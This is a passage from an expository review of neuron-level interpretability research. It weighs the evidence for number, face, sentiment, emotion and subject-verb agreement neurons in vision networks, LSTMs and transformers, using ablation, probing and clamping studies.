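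Neurons whose responses rise or fall with the number of dots arise easily. A filter with random weights responds to edges and bright patches, and the amount of these changes with the number of dots, even when the total area is constant. For example, one dot of 1,200 pixels has an outline about 123 pixels long, while 16 dots with the same total area have a combined outline of about 491 pixels.

Nasr and colleagues found some evidence against this mechanism in the trained network. Neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily with number made up only 0.5% of the last layer, and 0.9% and 2.3% of the two layers before it. Setting them all to zero hardly changed the tuned neurons. But the study counted a neuron as rising or falling only if it passed the number-selectivity test, preferred 1 or 30, and fit a straight line reasonably well. A neuron whose activation also depends on the size of the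 dots would fail that test, but could still supply the rising or falling input that the mechanism requires.

Untrained networks also contain neurons selective for the ratio or the difference between two quantities, according to work cited in *Multiple Numerical Representations Within Single Units of Deep Neural Networks* (Cho, 2026).

### Face neurons in random networks

The evidence for face neurons in untrained networks is better in one respect than the evidence for number neurons, because it includes a test on new images. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights 100 times and compared each neuron's response to faces with its response to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, 250 of the 43,264 neurons in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces (*p* < 0.001). Chance would produce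 about 40 at most. These neurons also responded more to faces than to other objects when the faces came from four sets of images that had not been used to select the neurons.

The neurons responded less to scrambled faces, so they were not just responding to an eye or a patch of skin. A random filter may respond this way without anything like a concept of a face, because it happens to match the coarse arrangement of light and dark areas that most frontal photographs of faces share.

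The same study looked for neurons selective for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories in untrained networks, and found them for only 39. These tended to be categories whose images were easy to tell apart from the rest, such as the gazania, a daisy-like flower. An untrained network is therefore a more demanding control for faces and flowers than for objects whose appearance varies widely.

A classifier that read 465 face-selective neurons detected faces about as well as one that read the whole layer. Another classifier did comparably well using only neurons selective for the other categories. The claim that information about faces is localised in the face-selective neurons would therefore be false even in a network where those neurons pass a test on new faces.

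### Did training produce the neuron?

Finding number-selective neurons in a network trained to recognise objects does not show that the training produced them, because untrained networks can contain them too. If a random network is at least as likely to contain such neurons, finding them in a trained network is no evidence that training was responsible.

The random networks show only that training isn't necessary for neurons to pass this particular test. The trained network's number neurons may come from its random starting weights, or training may have destroyed the original ones and formed others. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual neurons from the first training step to the last.

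Counting only the neurons that pass a significance threshold can miss differences in how well neurons perform before and after training. Le and colleagues' best face neuron was 81.7% accurate, compared with 67.0% for the best one in the same network before training.

Baek and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy when they trained their random networks on ImageNet with extra pictures of faces. The number of face-selective neurons fell, but the remaining ones became more selective and face detection improved. Training on 500 categories without recognisable faces made the neurons less selective and face detection worse. Training on ordinary ImageNet, which has no category for faces, also made the neurons less selective than before training. So training can strengthen or weaken a preference that random weights already provide, depending on the images and labels.

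### Why the number neurons disappear in larger tests

Zhang and Wu's main criticism was that 336 images are far too few to test 37,632 neurons. They repeated the test on the trained network with between 5 and 100 images for each combination of number and set. With 20 images, the share of selective neurons fell to about 2%. With 80, it was zero, so they concluded that the network has no number sense. In untrained networks, the share also fell quickly.

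The original result clearly did not hold up, and the test itself is a more likely cause than having many neurons and few images. The test requires the set of images to have no significant effect. Larger samples make smaller effects detectable, so this condition becomes harder to meet as images are added. Pure noise would leave about 369 selective neurons regardless of the number of images, so a count of zero cannot mean that the neurons are noise.

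For example, suppose that a neuron's average activations for the three sets differ only slightly, with a variance 0.5% as large as the variance among images of the same kind. Testing with seven images per combination would detect this effect in about one such neuron in 15, while testing with 80 would detect it in more than nine out of ten. A neuron in which the effect was detected would no longer count as number-selective, however strongly it responded to number. Zhang and Wu therefore showed that none of the neurons responds purely to number, but the neurons may still contain information about it.

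Their own experiments support this interpretation. They trained a network with the same architecture on 9,600 images to name the number of dots. It reached 95.6% accuracy, and 68.4% of its neurons were number-selective. When they made the size of the dots vary 50% more than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2%, and with 100 images per combination, none of the neurons were number-selective. Guessing among 16 numbers would score only 6.25%, so the network still had plenty of information about number even though none of its neurons passed the test.

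In comments published online (NeurIPS, 2020), a referee for the conference that accepted the paper raised similar concerns. The referee wrote that more selective neurons do not necessarily make for a better number sense, and that Zhang and Wu should have reported effect sizes and tested how well groups of neurons predict number. Adding images does not by itself shrink an effect size, such as the share of a neuron's variation that number explains. Measuring effect sizes on new images would also remove the selection effect. Nasr and colleagues drew their tuning curves from the same 336 images they had used to select the neurons, which makes the peaks look somewhat higher than they are.

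### Realistic images

Another possible reason for the failures is that the object classifiers were trained on photographs, which look nothing like white dots on a plain background. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, therefore generated images of everyday objects such as bottles, milk cartons and donuts. They trained some networks to identify the object, some to identify the number of objects, and some to do both, then tested them on 16,000 images.

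| Trained to name | Number-selective neurons | Share of last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The object | 147 | 0.39% |
| The number | 19 | 0.05% |
| Both | 71 | 0.19% |

The networks trained on number had the fewest selective neurons, yet they were good at the task, with an average F1 score of 0.64 across the 16 numbers on new images of familiar objects. Brandes and colleagues conclude that these networks represent number by patterns of activity across many neurons. This is plausible, but the counts of selective neurons are weak evidence for it. All three counts are below the 369 expected from pure noise, which suggests that neurons were again excluded for small differences between sets of images because the sample was large. One of the sets also showed different objects from the others.

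Classifiers trained to read number from the object network's layers did poorly, and Brandes and colleagues take this as strong evidence that learning to recognise objects is not enough. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, reached the opposite conclusion using photorealistic scenes. They found that activity patterns in networks trained on object recognition contained information about number that held up when the objects and the background changed. Untrained networks lacked such information and seemed to respond to simple visual properties of the whole scene instead.

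Brandes and colleagues suggest that their task was harder, with 16 closely spaced numbers instead of six widely spaced ones. Their object network had also learned only ten kinds of object. A network can tell a donut from a bottle without separating one donut from the next, but natural photographs may require it to separate objects from each other and from the background. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) proposes that training helps by teaching the network to make this separation. It compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one on real-world scenes and found that groups of neurons in the trained network represented number, although the training did not involve counting.

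So training does seem to add information about number that holds across different objects and scenery. But this information is in groups of neurons. According to Brandes and colleagues, the neurons Chapalain and colleagues had selected with dot images did no better than chance on realistic images, and leaving them out improved the predictions.

### What happens when the network learns to count

Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, followed number-selective neurons through further training. They taught a network already trained on object recognition to name the number of dots, from one to nine, in images where the dots varied in size, colour and position. Accuracy rose from 13.1%, close to chance, to 99.6%.

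In the top layer, only 2.9% of the original number neurons kept their preferred number, while 17% switched to a different number and 80% stopped being selective. If this skill depended on the original number neurons, most should have kept their preferred number. Deleting the few that kept it did not reduce accuracy, whereas deleting all the other neurons in the layer reduced it a great deal. The comparison is uneven, because the first group is small and the second is almost the whole layer, but it shows that the network could count without the neurons that kept their number.

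After training, 86% of the neurons in the top layer responded both to number and to other properties of the images, such as dot size. All of these neurons would fail the selectivity test, even though the network almost always counts correctly.

### Does anything depend on these neurons?

Truong, Noei and Karami (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also concluded that number-selective neurons were not critical to how the network as a whole represents number. They removed neurons from networks step by step to keep those that best accounted for behaviour in number tasks.

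There is one contrary result. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) describes neurons in an object classifier that respond most strongly to images with no dots. Removing them impaired judgements of zero specifically. But an object classifier has no output for number, so these judgements came from a classifier that the researchers added. The experiment shows that the added classifier relied on the neurons, but not whether the original network did. Researchers could find out with the category-by-category deletion test that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used on scene classifiers.

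## A sentiment classifier in a network trained to predict the next character

A network that predicts text one character at a time has to store information from much earlier in the text. A closing quotation mark, for example, is likely only if a quotation is open. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for neurons that store such information in networks trained on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux operating system.

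They concentrated on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text from beginning to end and update a set of memory cells after every character. The value of one cell after character *t* is

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t$$

The forget gate *f*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the cell's old value remains. The input gate *i*, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of a new value *g* is added. The network computes *f*, *i* and *g* from the latest character and the previous state of all the cells. Each cell counts as one neuron here, and its activation is its value *c*, usually squeezed into the range from −1 to 1.

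In principle, such a cell can easily track quotations. At an opening quotation mark, *f* = 0, *i* = 1 and *g* = 1 set the cell to 1. Inside the quotation, *f* = 1 and *i* = 0 leave it there, and at the closing mark *g* = −1 switches it to −1. To find out whether training produces such cells, Karpathy and his co-authors coloured passages of text by a cell's activation and read them. One cell was on inside quotations. Another started high at the beginning of each line and declined slowly until the line break, so it counted the line's length. Others responded to comments in the code, the condition of an "if" statement, or the depth of indentation.

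In one example, the quotation cell tracked a quotation about 230 characters long, although training could not directly detect dependencies longer than 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages and then also work on longer ones. The equation makes this plausible, since a forget gate of exactly 1 preserves a value over any distance. The gate must be very close to 1, because at 0.99 only 10% of the value would remain after 230 characters.

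The evidence for these cells consists of examples. The paper doesn't report how accurately the quotation cell tracks quotations, though this would have been easy to measure, because a short program could have labelled every character as inside or outside a quotation. The LSTM did better than a model that sees only the previous 20 characters, particularly on special characters that depend on text further back, which shows that the network uses some kind of distant information. Whether the cells in the coloured passages supplied this information is unknown, because the experimenters didn't delete any of them.

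### The sentiment neuron

Unlike an open quotation, a reviewer's opinion of a product can't be identified by a simple rule, but Radford and colleagues describe their sentiment neuron as a scaled-up example of the same phenomenon. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 cells on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters. A single pass through the reviews, the only one they made, took a month on four graphics processors. The network's only objective was to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always one character.

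They then ran the network on labelled texts, recorded the 4,096 activations after the last character of each, and trained a probe on these activations. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe classified 91.8% correctly as positive or negative. The best earlier system, a combination of 30 models, had reached 90.2%.

The probe also needed few labels. According to *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's summary of the work, 11 labelled sentences were enough to match an earlier network trained on 6,920. The probe worked best with an L1 penalty, which helps when most of its inputs are irrelevant. Eleven examples can be enough to find the direction and threshold of one very informative neuron, though they can't determine 4,096 separate weights.

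This prompted Radford and his co-authors to examine the probe's weights, which led them to a single neuron. They plotted a histogram of its final activations on IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, and found two clearly separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A threshold between the peaks classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A well-known method that learns from labelled reviews which words and three-word phrases indicate an opinion scored 91.87%, and the best system at the time reached 94.09%.

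This score is too high to be the result of luck in searching 4,096 neurons. The standard IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, half of them positive, so the best of that many uninformative neurons would score about 51%. The network learned from Amazon product reviews and the test used film reviews, so the neuron's success doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the Amazon data. But the paper doesn't report searching an untrained network for comparison.

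A probe on all 4,096 neurons scored 92.88%, only 0.58 points more than the single neuron, a difference of about 145 of the 25,000 reviews. Radford and colleagues concluded that almost all the information the network retains about sentiment is in this one neuron's value. But the small gain doesn't rule out a second copy of that information in the other neurons.

### What the neuron tracks

The neuron's activation changes as the network reads a review, so it reflects the tone of the latest passage more than that of the whole review. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shift it sharply. OpenAI also noticed large changes at the ends of phrases and sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the activation falls after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

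The network's representation of sentiment is also fairly specific to reviews of products and films. A probe on all its neurons did worse than systems trained specifically to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, or to judge whether opinions in a different collection of texts were positive or negative. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and his co-authors suggest that the network learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from product reviews, and that it relies mainly on the last few sentences of a long text.

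### Clamping the neuron

Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron's value while the network wrote reviews, and printed ten random samples, five with the neuron at +1 and five at −1. The network wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!" at +1, and in one review at −1 it described a purchase as "A waste of time and money."

They showed the effect only in these samples and did not measure it. The samples make a real effect likely, since all five reviews written at −1 contain a complaint and none of those written at +1 does. If clamping made no difference, the chance that all five complaints would be in the −1 group is 1 in 252. However, a reader has to judge which of the garbled texts contain complaints, and ten samples are too few for a good estimate of how often the method works. Control is also incomplete, since three of the five negative reviews open with praise, including "Great little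 item" and "great product but no seller".

A separate classifier could easily have measured the neuron's effect by scoring thousands of reviews written at each setting of the neuron, along with reviews written while some other neuron was clamped to the same values. The paper also doesn't report whether holding the neuron at its average makes the network worse at predicting the next character, which would show how much the network ordinarily relies on it.

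### Does a classifier need the neuron?

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the localisation claim by training one probe on all the neurons of Radford's network, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone. They used SST, IMDB, and two collections of short reviews, MR (films) and CR (products).

| The probe reads | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
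|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 neurons | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron barely changes a probe's accuracy, so the other 4,095 neurons contain nearly all the information the probe needs. On IMDB, those neurons do slightly better than the sentiment neuron alone.

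Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 probes on SST, each with 100 neurons picked at random, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including that neuron, so almost all of these probes worked without it. This is strong evidence that information about sentiment is widespread in the network. The sentiment neuron could still be unusual, because a probe with 100 inputs can add up many weak signals. When Donnelly and Roegiest tested neurons one at a time, many were poor predictors, though they report that some rivalled the sentiment neuron.

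Their claim that the neuron can make a classifier worse is much weaker. It rests on the 0.11-point gain on SST, which amounts to about two of the roughly 1,900 sentences, a fifth of the collection, that they set aside for testing. They also deleted each of the 4,096 neurons in turn and report that the most beneficial deletion raised accuracy to 92.15%, a gain of about seven sentences. Luck would easily produce a gain of that size in the best of 4,096 attempts.

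Sentiment neurons have formed in more than one training run. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a new network of the same type, and it developed a sentiment neuron, as did a reproduction by the chip company NVIDIA. In both, the neuron had the opposite sign, with high activations for negative reviews.

### Deleting a column or changing the network

Radford and his co-authors found that a classifier using only the sentiment neuron performs almost as well as one using every neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest found that a classifier also performs almost as well when only the sentiment neuron is left out. These results are compatible if the sentiment neuron and the others carry much of the same information about sentiment, but in that case the claim that almost all of this information is in one neuron is false.

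The neuron is closer to sufficient for some texts than for others. On IMDB, a probe using only this neuron makes 11% more errors than one using all the neurons. On SST, it makes 39% more. The short sentences in SST may contain too little information for this neuron, or they may express opinions in ways that only other neurons detect.

None of this shows whether the network needs the sentiment neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron's column from the table of activations only after the network had read every review with the neuron working. In an LSTM, each cell's gates depend on the previous state of all the cells, so the sentiment neuron can influence the other 4,095 at every character.

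Suppose that neuron *S* goes up by 1 for every favourable word and down by 1 for every unfavourable one, and that neuron *R* takes half of *S*'s previous value. After a favourable review, *S* might be 6 and *R* 3. A probe without the column for *S* can double its weight on *R* and do exactly as well as before. But if someone holds *S* at zero while the network reads, *R* is zero for every review. If *R* instead counted the words itself, holding *S* at zero would not affect it. Deleting the column gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether *R* is an independent estimate of sentiment or a copy of *S*.

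To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to hold the sentiment neuron at its average while the network reads each review, then train a new probe on the remaining neurons. Neither paper reports this experiment. The samples generated with the neuron clamped are consistent with both cases. A retrained classifier does not need the sentiment neuron, but the network may still need it to generate a negative review.

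### One word at the end

In the same study, Donnelly and Roegiest tested how easily the network's final state can mislead a classifier. They added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review, then repeated the test with "Terrible". They compared probes that read the activations after the last character, as Radford's did, with probes that read the average activations over the whole text.

| Text added | Last activations, SST | Average, SST | Last activations, IMDB | Average, IMDB |
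|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.76% | 88.03% | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| "Wonderful", once | 52.17% | 89.13% | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| "Terrible", once | 72.16% | 89.02% | 90.69% | 92.91% |
| Ten positive words | not tested | not tested | 50.30% | 89.73% |
| Ten negative words | not tested | not tested | 53.17% | 92.68% |

Slightly more than half of the sentences in SST are positive, so a score of 52% after "Wonderful" suggests that the probe classified almost all of them as positive. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and it took about ten words to make the probe misclassify reviews.

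This is what we would expect from neurons that follow the current tone. It is a problem for someone who wants to classify reviews, but probably not for the network, because the latest words are often the most useful for predicting the next character. The test is also a little harsh, since a human reader might no longer be sure that a one-sentence review is positive if it praises a film and then ends with "Terrible".

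The choice between last and average activations also affects how concentrated the information appears. Probes trained on average activations put substantial weight on more neurons than probes trained on the final state. So part of the sentiment neuron's prominence comes from reading the network at the end of the text.

### A structure neuron in a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a network can learn to predict the next amino acid just as it learns to predict the next character. In *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-only deep representation learning*, Alley, Khimulya and colleagues (2019) trained UniRep, a 1,900-cell network of the same type as Radford's, on about 24 million protein sequences.

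Parts of the chain coil into spirals called alpha helices, and others line up as beta sheets. UniRep's training data did not include these structures. But some amino acids are more common in helices than in sheets, so estimating the local structure should help the network predict the next amino acid. One neuron had a correlation of 0.33 with the presence of a helix and −0.35 with the presence of a sheet.

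These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.33 means the neuron accounts for about 11% of the variation in the helix labels. If its activations are normally distributed both inside and outside helices, its AUROC for finding helices is roughly 0.7, far below the sentiment neuron's on reviews. The paper reports *p*-values below 0.00001 and 0.000002. Multiplying these bounds by the 1,900 neurons searched gives 0.019 and 0.004, so the result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. The group also looked for correlations with other properties, which adds to the number of tests.

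Two further observations support the finding. The neuron's activation, averaged over many helices and sheets from different proteins, followed a distinct pattern along the length of each, which suggests that it doesn't merely respond to particular amino acids. The neuron also picked out the helices in a protein that people had designed from scratch, a kind that makes up only about one in ten million of the training sequences. But this was a single example, and Alley and colleagues did not clamp or ablate the neuron. UniRep shows that the approach can carry over to a very different kind of sequence, but its evidence is only about prediction.

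### Sentiment as a direction in later models

Most language models since about 2018 have been transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to them. The layers read and write these numbers through matrices, which can use a weighted combination of many numbers as easily as a single one. Little in this design therefore pushes training to store sentiment in a single number.

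An LSTM may tend to store information in single neurons, as Radford and colleagues suggest, because each cell has its own gates. The network can preserve the reviewer's opinion in one cell by keeping that cell's forget gate near 1, whereas spreading the opinion across 50 cells would require it to coordinate 50 gates.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched the transformers GPT-2 and Pythia for a direction, a set of weights *v* that turns the list of numbers *h* into one sentiment score, *h* · *v*. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average *h* for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. All five methods gave similar directions, although the group used only a few dozen adjectives, and each direction had weights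 spread over many of the numbers in *h*.

They also measured the effect of changing the sentiment score, which the LSTM paper had shown only in samples. To delete a direction of length 1, one subtracts its contribution from the list:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Researchers deleted the sentiment direction at every token and layer while Pythia classified SST reviews. They used only reviews that the intact model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, while deleting random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Guessing would score 50%, so the deletion removed 76% of the model's accuracy above chance. In another experiment, they replaced only one text's score along the sentiment direction with the score from a text with the opposite label. This reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases with their best direction, compared with 0.6% with a random one.

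Much of the information was at punctuation marks. Deleting the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half the total loss. The model seems to store a summary of a phrase at the comma that follows it. The LSTM's sentiment neuron may have done something similar when it shifted at the ends of sentences.

Tigges and colleagues also found single neurons in GPT-2 whose output pushes the list of numbers along the sentiment direction. One fires on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on "but" after "not bad". These neurons seem to correct the score when the context reverses a word's meaning. The evidence is anecdotal because it comes from a few of the texts that activate them.

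*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) found a comparable direction without using texts labelled positive or negative. The method averages the model's activations over about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then finds the direction along which the nine averages differ most. In Llama-3-8B, this "valence axis" separated positive from negative SST sentences with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labels. Both figures are low for this dataset. The sentiment neuron alone classifies 88.5% of SST sentences correctly, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.95 if its activations were normally distributed.

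The importance of the axis varied greatly between models. Deleting it lowered accuracy on SST from 88.0% to 82.5% in Llama-3-8B, but from 87.6% to 50.5%, about chance, in Qwen3-8B. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average, although Radwan tried only three per model. Llama must have other ways of recognising sentiment, since its accuracy stays high without the axis.

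### Emotion neurons

Other researchers have kept looking for neurons, but for particular emotions and in much larger groups. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, present their work as an extension of the sentiment neuron. They had two Llama-3.1 models read dialogues labelled with one of six emotions and recorded how often each neuron in the feedforward layers was active for each emotion. After rescaling these frequencies to add up to 1, they computed the entropy

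$$H_u=-\sum_{e}p_{u,e}\log p_{u,e}$$

where *p*ᵤ,ₑ is neuron *u*'s share for emotion *e*. The entropy is zero for a neuron that is active for only one emotion and log 6, or 1.79, for one that is equally active for all six. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as emotion neurons. In the smaller model, this gave between 1,070 and 1,882 neurons per emotion. The formula takes no account of how often a neuron fires, so a neuron that fired on a single token would have a perfect score.

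The effects of zeroing these neurons varied widely. In the smaller model, zeroing the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. Zeroing the happiness neurons hardly affected accuracy on happiness, and zeroing the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the larger model, zeroing the disgust neurons made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate in such cases.

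In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected neurons in much the same way in the same smaller model but tested them on different dialogues. Setting the neurons to zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions. Accuracy on disgust rose by 3.5 points, whereas the earlier study had found a drop of 59 points. The effect of these neurons evidently depends heavily on the texts. Accuracy on a single emotion is also a poor measure, because a damaged model that answers "anger" more often will get more angry dialogues right even if it has become worse at telling emotions apart.

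Zheng and her co-authors attribute the increases to a flaw in the masking method. They replaced it with one that selects neurons by a different criterion, reduces their activations instead of setting them to zero, and strengthens the intervention whenever accuracy has not fallen. Accuracy then fell for every emotion, by 8 to 14 points. They adjusted the method on separate data from the final test, so the drop is real. But strengthening an intervention until accuracy falls can't provide much evidence that the method has found the right neurons. Random neurons might give the same result under the same treatment, and the paper's comparison of masking methods doesn't include any.

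Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, also criticise the earlier masking results as inconsistent. They combined the two approaches by finding a direction for each emotion in Llama-3.2-3B, then ranking the neurons in each layer by how strongly they push the model's activations along it. Setting the top two to four neurons per layer to zero produced most of the drop in the emotion's score, and zeroing up to 128 per layer added little. This suggests that the model relies heavily on a few neurons per layer for each emotion, but the test is partly circular. The score measures activity along the same directions used to rank the neurons, so zeroing the top-ranked ones was almost bound to lower it.

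Wang and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from the text the model writes. They made the model express the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases, without instructing it to do so, by adjusting the neurons and other components they had identified. GPT-4o-mini judged the emotions, and people checked its judgements. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) reports causal evidence for emotion-sensitive neurons in three models that process speech.

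## Grammar neurons in networks trained to predict words or translate

In English, a present-tense verb has to match its subject in grammatical number, singular or plural, even when other words come between them:

- The boy near the cars greets the guy.
- The boys near the car greet the guy.

In both sentences, the noun closest to the verb differs in number from the subject, so a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong form. To test a next-word predictor, researchers give it the sentence up to the verb and compare the probabilities it assigns to "greets" and "greet". It is scored as correct if it assigns the higher probability to the right form, so guessing scores 50%.

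Subject-verb agreement is easier to test than sentiment because researchers can delete a neuron and measure the effect on the network's ordinary output, without adding a classifier. The training data doesn't label subjects as singular or plural, but the next word is often a verb that must agree with the subject, so the network's output depends on the subject's number.

### A search by damage

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM that another group had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. It has two layers of 650 cells. They generated test sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, then set each of the 1,300 neurons to zero in turn and repeated the test. Two neurons in the second layer, numbers 776 and 988, stood out:

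| Sentences | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car ..." | 92.0% | 48.0% | loss under 10 points |
| "The boys near the cars ..." | 99.0% | 78.3% | loss under 10 points |
| "The boy near the cars ..." | 87.2% | loss under 10 points | 54.2% |
| "The boy near the car ..." | 99.2% | loss under 10 points | loss under 10 points |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | loss under 10 points |

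Deleting neuron 776 sharply lowers accuracy only when the subject is plural, and deleting neuron 988 does so only when it is singular. No other neuron's deletion consistently lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences to about 50%. These losses are too large to be due to chance. If each deletion changed a random 5% of the answers, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the worst of 1,300 deletions would lower accuracy on 600 sentences by about three percentage points.

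The natural sentences would have revealed the plural neuron but not the singular one, probably because they mix easy and difficult cases. Overall accuracy had a similar weakness as a measure of damage to scene classifiers.

### How the two neurons store the number

The two neurons work much like the quotation cell described earlier. When the network reads a plural subject, the plural neuron's input gate opens and the cell takes on a strongly negative value. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so a noun between the subject and the verb, such as "car", can't overwrite the value. The singular neuron does the same for singular subjects. Its weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so multiplying them by the cell's negative value raises the probability of those forms.

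The input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the grammatical number.

Some other part of the network has to control these gates. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe with an L2 penalty to predict, at each word, how many grammatical phrases were still incomplete. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count rises to six at "teachers" and falls to two at "are". The probe accounted for 85% of the variation in this count, and neuron 1150 had one of the largest weights.

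This neuron's activation stays high from the subject to its verb, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and drops right afterwards. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number neurons are exceptionally positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections), and those to the input gates are exceptionally negative (16.2 and 7.2 below). While neuron 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number neurons to keep their values rather than take in new ones.

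This is better evidence than a high probe score, because the connections are part of the network itself. The ablation evidence for neuron 1150 is weaker. Deleting all the neurons with unusually large probe weights did more damage than deleting random sets of the same size in four of five tests, and the fifth result fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.052). But most of these neurons showed no pattern the researchers could interpret, and deleting neuron 1150 alone did not have the consistent effect that deleting either number neuron had.

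### What the search by damage missed

Deleting any single neuron hardly changed the network's accuracy on simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", so the network must have other information about number. To find out how long this information lasts, the researchers trained a probe on the activations at the subject and tested it at every later word. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number.

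When the probe read either of the two number neurons, its AUROC stayed high up to the verb. When it read all the other neurons, it did well for several words, but its AUROC fell to about zero at the second noun. An AUROC of zero means that the probe's ranking is exactly reversed. The ranking flipped because the other neurons now carried the number of the latest noun.

Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range number neurons. While the network reads the subject, each neuron predicts the subject's number with an AUROC above 0.9. Deleting all ten significantly lowered accuracy on the simple sentences, compared with 1,000 deletions of ten random neurons.

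Either kind of search alone would have been misleading. Decoding the subject's number from simple sentences would find at least 12 neurons that encode it well, but would not show that only two of them preserve it past another noun. Deleting neurons one at a time finds those two but misses the others, because they can compensate for each other's loss. Deleting every pair would reveal more, but the network has 844,350 pairs. Decoding takes much less computation, since one pass through the sentences gives the activations of every neuron.

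The localisation claim therefore holds only when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. In that case the network depends on two neurons for the subject's number, although many neurons carry it right after the subject.

### Twenty Italian networks

According to the 2019 paper, its key findings also held for networks trained from other random starting weights. In the follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this systematically in Italian, using one existing network and 19 new ones, which differed only in their random starting weights.

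Deleting a single neuron did not reduce accuracy to 50% in any of the 20 networks. In the existing network, for example, deleting the most important neuron lowered accuracy on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun from 94% to 75%. The researchers then ranked the neurons by how much deleting each one alone lowered accuracy, and deleted them in groups, starting from the top. Deleting fewer than four neurons reduced accuracy on those sentences to 50% in every network, and the average number needed was two.

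Deleting more of the top neurons lowered accuracy past 50% to about 10%, so the networks chose the singular verb almost every time. They evidently use the singular by default, and the deleted neurons mainly supply the information that the subject is plural. An accuracy of 50% therefore has no special significance here, and a network can score 50% while still containing some information about number.

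The top neurons had similar gate activity in 19 of the 20 networks. Seven of these networks had a neuron that stored both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. The rest used a neuron specific to the plural. A single training run would have misled researchers about how many neurons are involved and how they encode grammatical number, but the basic mechanism clearly recurs across networks.

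Italian adjectives must also match the subject's gender, as in "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is beautiful"), where "bello" is masculine. The same method found gender neurons in all 20 networks. When the subject and the intervening noun differed in gender, deleting the top three neurons lowered average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. Deleting more neurons didn't push accuracy well below 50%, so the networks seem to have no default gender.

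### Two subjects at once

If only a few neurons can carry a subject's number past another noun, the network should fail when it has to remember two subjects at once. The follow-up tested this with Italian sentences of this form:

- The boy that the girls near the women love knows the farmer.

The network has to store the number of "boy" until "knows", and in the meantime the number of "girls" until "love". The number neuron is already storing the number of "boy" when "girls" appears, so the researchers predicted that the network would get the outer verb right and the inner one wrong, although the inner verb is closer to its subject.

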